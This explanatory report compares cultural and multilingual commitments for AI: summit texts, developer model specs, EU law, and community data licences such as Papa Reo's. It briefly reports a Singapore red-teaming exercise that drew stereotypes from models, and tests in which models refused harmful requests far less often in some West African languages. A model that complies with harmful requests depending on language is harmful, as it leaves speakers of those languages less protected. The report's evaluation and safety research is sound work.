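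UNESCO's roadmap is mostly about language. It addresses culture through the data, the design of tools and a request that researchers test for "cultural nuance". It also includes signed languages and haptic languages, which deafblind people use by touch, according to ENCATC's *Global Roadmap for Multilingualism in the Digital Era*, a summary of the published text. UNESCO wants everyone involved to monitor progress with "clear indicators and benchmarks", but the draft contains none and leaves the concrete steps and the monitoring to a later action plan.

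### What developers let vary from place to place

The rules that companies write for their own models probably affect users more than any summit text, because developers use these rules in training.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company wants Claude to give people from many traditions, religions and worldviews good reason to welcome it, and to avoid flattening the differences between them. On contested political questions, Claude should normally give balanced information and keep its own opinion to itself. A business that builds a product on Claude can change that default within limits. A short list of prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, stays the same for every customer in every country. Claude should also state clear facts plainly, even when they are unwelcome.

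Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should answer in the user's language and try to be relevant to the user's culture, but it shouldn't assume that its default values or stances change as well. On ethical questions, it should usually describe the relevant laws, customs and cultural views without taking a side, but it should say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. Developers and users can adjust the tone and many other defaults, but there are some rules they cannot change.

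Under OpenAI's rules, if a Jordanian asks in Arabic for help planning a wedding, the model should use Jordanian costs, customs and forms of address. If he then asks whether parents should have a say in whom their children marry, the model can explain the different views Jordanians hold, but it shouldn't take a more traditional position itself just because he wrote in Arabic.

This approach avoids some problems that critics of cultural matching have raised. For example, a Jordanian woman who disagrees with her family gets the same default treatment as a woman in Helsinki. The approach resembles Kazeev and Phan's idea of a fixed floor with room for variation above it.

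A company that uses the same default everywhere treats countries consistently, but that default isn't necessarily neutral, because it can fit some countries much better than others. GPT-4o's default, for example, suited Finland far better than Jordan. The instruction to stay balanced should reduce the problem in conversation.

Both companies describe how they want their models to behave, but neither document sets a target for cultural fit or assigns an outsider to check it. A Persian speaker whose assistant mishandles taarof could fairly say that it had fallen short of the company's aim, but she couldn't point to a test it had failed.

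### The promises compared

None of these texts creates a legal duty to serve any culture well, so "who is bound" in the table means who has accepted the promise or is supposed to act on it.

| Text | Who is bound | What they should do | Language or culture | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi commitments (second one) | At least eleven companies | Improve tests for under-represented languages and cultural contexts | Both | The companies report on themselves |
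| New Delhi Declaration | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Widen access to AI and share tools | Mostly access | Nobody in particular |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | UNESCO's member states | Protect diversity and examine AI's effects on language | Both | States report to UNESCO |
| UNESCO roadmap, 2025 | Seven groups, none formally | Involve communities and respect their decisions about data | Mostly language | Left to a later action plan |
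| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic | Train Claude to serve people with very different worldviews | Culture, in general terms | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI | Train models to fit the user's language and setting but keep the same default values | Both | OpenAI |

The last column is the weakest. In most rows, whoever made the promise also decides whether they have kept it.

### When adding languages is enough

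A company could satisfy the New Delhi commitment on testing almost entirely by adding languages and publishing scores. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026), Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, from civil society and research groups in the United States, Europe and India, worry that the commitment will become a "box-checking exercise". Their example is a developer translating an English health test into an Indian language. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so the translated test may leave out questions that Indian patients ask about its symptoms and treatment. A model could get an excellent score in Hindi without being tested on whether it can advise a patient who is hiding the disease from the neighbours.

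An overall score can also rise without any improvement for the people the model serves badly. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 85 in nine languages and 35 in Hausa, an average of 80. The developer adds five European languages, in which the model scores 90. The average rises to 83, and the developer can report more languages and a better result, although nothing has changed for Hausa speakers. The Frontier Model Forum advises reporting each language separately, along with how much the human raters disagreed, which would expose this problem.

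Tests in more languages would still be useful. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research review that found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test. Developers would learn something new from even a translated test in these languages. They might find that a model can't understand a simple medical question, and there is little point in testing how it speaks to patients before fixing that.

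Developers can also choose to test for culture under the same commitment, which can reveal local preferences and biases that a count of supported languages would miss. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, built a set of health tests called Samiksha with India's ASHA workers, who provide basic health care in their own communities. The workers explained which terms people use and how long an answer they want. In Singapore, a government agency ran an exercise in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get models to produce stereotypes in regional languages. They succeeded over 1,000 times, revealing geographic, ethnic and gender biases.

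Other promises can't be met by adding languages. If a community decides that nobody may train a model on its ceremonial songs, a company that follows UNESCO's roadmap has to leave them out, even though this reduces its coverage. Better Arabic wouldn't help OpenAI keep its default values constant either, since that rule is about what the model says in Arabic. It might make the rule harder to keep if the model also picks up more of Arabic speakers' opinions, as the Danish and Dutch results suggest it could.

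### The case for starting with voluntary tests

The best defence of the New Delhi commitments is that nobody can write a sensible rule about cultural performance yet. A regulator would first need tests in the relevant languages, a record of how current models do on them, and some idea of how quickly models can improve. Without these, the regulator might set the requirement far too high or too low. For example, no model in the *MSQA* study scored 80, though requiring that score might sound modest. Voluntary testing could provide this evidence before anyone's licence or contract depends on the results.

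The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that "there were any commitments at all" and said he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. He was thinking of public safety in general rather than cultural fit. Bhatia and colleagues criticize the commitments but also call them "an essential first step".

A voluntary promise that included most of the leading American developers was perhaps the most that India could get, because the United States opposed global rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech at the summit and encouraged other countries to build their own capabilities on top of American technology.

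The defence depends on what companies publish. The commitment is flexible enough that OpenAI could test its models on one set of Tamil questions and Google on another, with neither releasing the questions. A regulator then couldn't compare the companies' models or tell whether either company's had improved. Bhatia and colleagues therefore want companies to publish detailed results regularly, including for problems they decide not to fix, and to tell the communities that helped them what has changed.

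Bhatia and colleagues also want independent researchers to run their own tests. Some companies already give outside researchers access to their models, but they choose who gets it. Bhatia and colleagues propose protecting anyone who tests a model in good faith from legal threats, as some software companies already do for people who look for security flaws. A university in Lagos could then test a model in Yoruba without asking the developer's permission.

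Governments can give companies more reason to keep voluntary promises. Before the summit, CeRAI, a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, suggested that India could make adopting voluntary frameworks a condition for public contracts or money from the national AI programme. A health ministry buying a chatbot for Tamil-speaking patients could then ask to see its Tamil results and have ASHA workers try it before paying.

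## Proposals for legal duties and community control

Olofsson (2026) argues in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* that no major jurisdiction has AI rules to stop a hospital from using a system that is reliable in one language and unreliable in another. Olofsson, who works on AI governance at the United Nations, points out that the European Union's AI Act doesn't require high-risk systems to work equally well in the languages of the people they serve. By her account, South Korea's AI Basic Act covers transparency and safety but not languages, and the OECD's AI principles call for inclusive growth without explaining what that means for speakers of smaller languages. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, doesn't address the matter either.

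### What European law requires, and when

The EU's rules come closer to covering language than Olofsson suggests. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are "sufficiently representative" for the purpose, including of the people on whom customers will use the system. The data must also suit the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting". Developers have to look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. *Article 13* also requires them to tell customers how accurate a system is, what could reduce its accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for specific groups.

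Neither article mentions language, but a regulator could try to apply both to it. Suppose a job agency in Brussels buys a system that ranks applicants, and the developer has tested it only on applications in French, though many applicants write in Dutch. The regulator could argue that the test data didn't represent them and that the developer should have warned the agency. But if the developer had tested the system in Dutch and reported that it did worse, the agency could perhaps still have used it lawfully. Olofsson is therefore right that the Act doesn't require equal performance, but she goes too far in saying that no mechanism exists.

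Nobody can test this argument yet. Olofsson wrote in April 2026 that the Act would be in full force that August, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Even then, they will not normally protect someone who asks a general chatbot about a quarrel with a brother.

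Other kinds of law leave gaps too. *No language left behind?* (Birnie, 2025) examines two European treaties that protect minorities and their languages. Both predate widespread internet use, and their media provisions focus on radio and television. Human rights law protects people's freedom to seek information, but doesn't give a Gaelic speaker a right to a chatbot that works in Gaelic. In 2024 the UN General Assembly called for AI that preserves linguistic diversity and takes account of it in training data, but this hasn't led to specific duties.

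Birnie proposes one framework or body to oversee the whole process, from whether people can type a language's characters to whether the system's answers are accurate. That would help with problems that fall between two authorities. For example, a language ministry can pay for a keyboard but has no power over an American company's training data. The proposal is general, and Birnie doesn't say which existing body would give up authority to the new one.

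### More data, or a duty to perform

Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, propose mostly public support. All of them worked at Cohere or its research lab. They want governments and funders to:

- help people create open test sets, some translated so that scores are comparable across languages and some written for a particular language;
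- pay for long-term work by human annotators in endangered languages;
- encourage companies to report which languages a model supports and how well it performs in each;
- review which languages safety research covers;
- fund research in languages other than English and give researchers more computing power, especially where it is scarce.

They expect the gap to widen without such help. A model that is already good at a language can write extra training text in it and grade other models' answers, while a language without a good model gets little of either. In parts of Africa and South-East Asia, researchers struggle to afford even to test existing models.

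Money won't remove every obstacle. The Aya project, in which volunteers wrote training examples for Cohere, initially had a motivated group of 35 Burmese speakers, but they stopped contributing when civil war broke out in Myanmar. Elsewhere, power cuts ended volunteers' video calls. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it could benefit from the public data it recommends, but so could its competitors and universities.

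Olofsson thinks programmes of this kind address the wrong problem. She calls the belief that people are included once their language is in the training data a "dataset fallacy". She wants the law to treat a high-risk system's reliability in all relevant languages as a safety requirement, just as a car's brakes have to work in the rain. Some of her evidence supports this. In one 2026 test, models refused harmful requests less than half as often in some West African languages as in English. Another test, UbuntuGuard, which uses queries from 155 experts in six African countries, showed that English-based tests overestimate how safe models are in other languages.

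Legislators would have to decide whether to require equal performance across languages or a minimum level in each. Suppose a health service's chatbot is right 95% of the time in English and 80% in Yoruba. The developer could achieve equality by making the English version worse, which would help nobody. A minimum of 90% in both languages avoids that, but the developer might withdraw the Yoruba version instead of improving it. The law would also need to require an alternative for Yoruba speakers in that case, such as a phone line with an interpreter.

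Olofsson also wants governments to stop treating test scores as the main measure of inclusion. That is reasonable for inclusion, but it is in some tension with her safety requirement, because a regulator would need some kind of test to show that a system was unreliable.

### Assessing harm to a culture

A reliable system can still depict people in a way they find demeaning. *Response to call for input for EMRTD Study*, a submission to the UN human rights office by Reyez-Cruz, Kiden and colleagues (2025), recommends cultural impact assessments. Their project is funded by Responsible AI UK, a British research network. An assessor would look for gaps in the training data and test the system in many cultural situations, before and after release. People from the cultures concerned could complain, and the developer would have to respond and publish its reasons for any changes.

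For Africa, Asia and other parts of what they call the Global Majority, the researchers want a broader "decoloniality impact assessment" to be compulsory. It would also cover who benefits from a system, whether the system displaces local knowledge, whether communities control their data and whether they took part in its design. This scope is much wider than that of the linguistic impact assessments proposed in UNESCO's roadmap.

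The proposal draws on workshops about AI-generated images with 59 people in 19 countries. Swiss participants recognised the mountains and cheese as stereotypes, but noted that their own government uses them to attract tourists. Ugandans objected to pictures that showed their country as extremely rural even when the prompt asked for a city. Irish participants were amused by the first pictures of Guinness, but less so as more appeared. An assessor who only counted stereotypes would treat all three cases alike, so the people depicted have to take part in the assessment. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for a chatbot's advice, where the cultural mistake may be something the reply leaves out.

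In *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) focus more on who manages language data and who is responsible for harm. They want laws that require developers to include diverse languages in training data and disclose how they build and use models. They also want users to be able to report and correct misunderstandings. Their paper mostly reviews earlier research, and it proposes an agenda but no draft rules.

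*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022) proposes a Data Stewardship Organization, in which people with rights in a collection of language data and others with a stake in it would decide together how to build and manage it. A publisher, an archive and a group of speakers could each have a say, which they don't have when a company copies their text from the web.

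### Goals and meanings set by speakers

In *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* (July 2026), the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which promotes a multilingual internet, announces a guide that communities can use to find out how well AI represents their language, decide what they want next and work out what data that requires. One community might only want its language to be searchable online, while another might want a translation tool or a full assistant. The guide also covers consent, ownership and the accuracy of cultural knowledge.

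*Finalizing the MVD Framework* (Vergnolle, 2026), sent to CODI's working group in April, contains an AI-written summary of a draft that combines an index of how ready a language is for AI with a technical model of the data each AI ability needs. The framework should help communities that don't know whether they need ten hours of recordings or a thousand, but it can't make companies use the recordings or prevent companies from taking them. CODI still has to turn the framework into a usable toolkit.

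In the *Cagliari Statement on Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI* (2026), the philosophers Çimendereli, Contesi and Mizumoto object to models that treat English usage as the authority for other languages. For example, a model asked in Japanese whether a remark was rude might judge it by the meaning of the English word "rude". They call on developers to give each language its own alignment, "grounded in rich data on how ordinary speakers actually use their words".

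An AI agent posting as Aheng on a philosophy blog objected to the statement, arguing that data on ordinary usage would give authority to the majority within each language and disadvantage dialects. Filippo Contesi, one of the statement's creators, replied that speakers differ in expertise, so developers needn't follow the majority, and that a language deserves more respect than one user's peculiar usage. His first point leaves open who would choose the experts. His second doesn't help with dialects, since a dialect such as Iraqi Arabic has millions of speakers. Developers could avoid much of the difficulty by recording usage separately for each dialect, though that would cost more.

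### Masakhane and Papa Reo

Some communities are not waiting for a law. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, has more than 2,000 members, according to Olofsson. Its principles are that communities should choose the data that represent them, keep ownership of the data and decide how others use them. Masakhane has also joined the Gates Foundation's coalition, which has a plan for open licences. Community control and open licences are compatible if speakers choose an open licence themselves, but less so if a funder makes it a condition of a grant.

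The best-documented example is Papa Reo, a New Zealand project to build language technology, starting with te reo Māori, the Māori language. Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north, runs the project. Five iwi (tribes) collectively own Te Hiku, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ. Its archive holds more than 30 years of recordings, or around 1,000 hours of Māori speech. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku trains its models only on material that people contributed with full consent, and that contributors still own what they gave.

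Te Hiku has used these recordings to build several language tools. With Dragonfly, a local data science company, it made an automatic transcription tool, which Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* calls the first of its kind. It also made a synthetic Māori voice. In *Science*, Kukutai (2024) describes an app that teaches pronunciation and another to which tribal radio stations upload programmes. Te Hiku's speech recognition is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Māori text-to-speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026). The error rate is therefore more than twice as high for mixed speech.

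Outsiders can use some of these tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service that lets other programs use the models. It may grant access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Kukutai reports that it forbids surveillance, tracking, and building collections of Māori text or speech. A developer could ask to add Māori dictation to a school app but couldn't save the transcripts to train a rival model.

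Te Hiku's approach has influenced the government. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* uses the Kaitiakitanga licence, with Te Hiku's permission, as the default for Māori cultural content that a state innovation lab helps to produce. The lab puts the terms inside each image, report or video so that they don't get lost when someone copies the file.

These proposals differ in who would have to act and in what they could change:

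| Proposal | Who would have to act | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Open data, tests and computing power | Governments and funders | Mostly language; locally written tests can cover cultural knowledge |
| Reliability as a safety requirement | Legislators and regulators | Language |
| One framework for language rights and AI | Governments and international bodies | Language |
| Cultural impact assessments | Developers and regulators | Cultural knowledge; the decolonial version adds power |
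| Data stewardship and accountability | Legislators and developers | Language and power |
| CODI's readiness framework | Language communities | Language, cultural knowledge and power over a community's own data |
| Separate alignment for each language | Developers | Language and the cultural knowledge in word meanings |
| Community ownership and guardianship licences | Communities and those who want their data | Power |

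### Open licences or guardianship

Peppin and colleagues want open test sets so that anyone can check a model, including a student with no budget. Open training data have a similar advantage. If Te Hiku published its 1,000 hours of recordings, every large developer could use them, and Māori speakers might soon get better answers from the assistants already on their phones.

Te Hiku replies that opening a resource to everyone mostly benefits those who can afford to exploit it. Many Māori lack the money and computing power to build on open data, while a large company could train a product on the recordings and sell it back to them. Te Hiku sees this as a digital form of colonisation. The licence has a drawback, since a Māori speaker who prefers a commercial assistant may get worse Māori from it. But the owners of the recordings can decide whether to accept this drawback, and they can still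 make an agreement with a company later.

A licence also protects only the data its owner controls, not Māori text that a company finds elsewhere on the web. A small broadcaster would also have trouble proving that a secret training set contained its recordings. The First Nations principles in Tech Policy Press' *Digital sovereignty means breaking the Western monopoly on AI meaning* help because they include possession of data as well as ownership, control and access. A community that keeps the files on its own computers and lets others use only the finished tool doesn't have to rely entirely on legal enforcement.

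Legal duties could make the conflict worse. If a law forced developers to include more languages in their training data, as Shi and DiFranzo propose, a company might use it to justify taking Māori recordings against the owners' wishes. Such a law would need an exception for communities that refuse to share their data. Tests are easier to share than training data, because a few hundred questions reveal much less than an archive of elders' voices. A regulator should still keep some questions secret, since developers can train models on any test they can read.

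### What it costs a small language

Dragonfly's *Partnership for Papa Reo* (2019) reports a public investment of $13 million, which RNZ says was to last seven years from 2020. At that price, 100 languages would cost $1.3 billion, though each further language should cost less because Papa Reo is also meant to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools. However, few of those communities have the support of a wealthy government or a radio station with 30 years of recordings.

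Running a tool also costs money. *Māori text-to-speech model spurns Big Tech's values* describes a separate voice model, which a researcher named Keegan plans to entrust to three iwi instead of a university. A company donated a year of web hosting and computing power for the model. After that, the iwi might be unable to afford to keep it online, even if they have full authority over it.

Birnie points out that companies have little commercial reason to fill the gap, because small languages bring few customers. A legal duty would give them one, but it could also hurt small firms, since Google can pay for tests in 20 languages much more easily than a start-up in Accra can. Reyez-Cruz and colleagues recognise that regulation can shut out small companies and want governments to provide standards and guidance alongside it. Publicly funded tests would help more, because once a government has paid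 for a good Twi health test, every developer can use it. Peppin and colleagues' proposals would therefore make Olofsson's requirement cheaper to meet.

### Who can speak for a community

Papa Reo benefits from institutions that existed long before it. Te Hiku answers to five northern iwi, whose elders encouraged it to take up technology in 2013, and people who dislike its decisions know whom to approach. Even so, there is no single Māori owner. The separate voice model would go instead to Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the iwi of its speaker, Katipa.

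Ownership can also be disputed within a group. Te Hiku's contributors keep ownership of their recordings, but an interviewee named Shedlock told The Spinoff that individual ownership of data is very much a Pākehā (New Zealand European) idea. In Shedlock's view, information about a family or tribe belongs to all its members. If a woman records her grandmother's account of a family dispute and her cousins object, a licence that requires only the woman's consent won't resolve their objection.

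An owner is much harder to identify for Arabic or Hausa, which are spoken in many countries. Masakhane's researchers know their languages well, but speakers didn't elect them. A government could claim ownership, but that would carry the dangers described earlier.

Supporters of community control can answer that they needn't find one voice for a whole language. Decisions can stay with the people responsible for a particular archive, radio station or set of songs, and different groups can make different choices. RNZ lists such conditions for one set of archive recordings. Nobody may rebroadcast or reuse them except as agreed, and a review must check how well the tools handle dialect and names no longer in use. This works for data but not for the behaviour of a general chatbot, which may serve every Hausa speaker. A panel with members from different regions, generations and religions would be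 better for overseeing the chatbot than a single owner, provided it publishes its disagreements.

### Could a regulator enforce any of this?

In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to work out the technical details of the EU's rules for high-risk AI, and they missed their August 2025 deadline. Standards are voluntary, but companies use them to learn how to comply, and authorities use them to decide what to check. The Commission cited the missing standards as a reason for postponing the rules. Experts couldn't agree in time on standards for accuracy and data quality, so a standard for respecting local customs would probably take longer.

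Even a simple comparison of languages needs more test questions than people might expect. Suppose a benefits chatbot answers 92 of 100 questions correctly in Swedish and 84 of 100 in Northern Sámi, which has far fewer speakers. With n questions in each language and shares of correct answers p₁ and p₂, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

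With 100 questions, the margin of error is 8.9 points, so the developer could argue that the 8-point gap was chance. Using 400 questions reduces the margin to 4.5 points and rules out that argument, but somebody has to find Sámi speakers to write or check that many. Translated Swedish questions may leave out reindeer herding, and if the speakers write new questions, the developer can object that they were harder than the Swedish ones.

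UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* warns that AI systems still can't be systematically tested for safety in most low-resource languages. It recommends working in stages, starting with recognising the script and understanding the language, then moving to following instructions and reasoning in context, and only later to full alignment and monitoring.

Legislators could set legal duties in the same order. They could already require developers to publish results for each language, which would replace the EU's vague "when appropriate" with a clear obligation and go further than the New Delhi commitments. Duties covering factual errors about medicines or benefits could come next, since people can check those facts.

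A pass mark is a poor way to regulate an AI system's manners and values, because scores depend so much on how testers ask the questions. Regulators could instead check whether a developer paid local people to try the system, published what they found and answered complaints. A company could do all this without learning anything, so the local testers would need the right to publish their own report.

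Te Hiku's journal article, *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, presents Māori self-determination as a way of life informed by custom, and explicitly not as a system of rules or legal clauses. A New Zealand regulator couldn't write that into a standard, but could require a company to have an agreement with the guardians before using their recordings. The first enforceable rule for the Sámi benefits chatbot might be simpler, requiring it to transfer the caller to a person who speaks the language if it fails a basic comprehension test.
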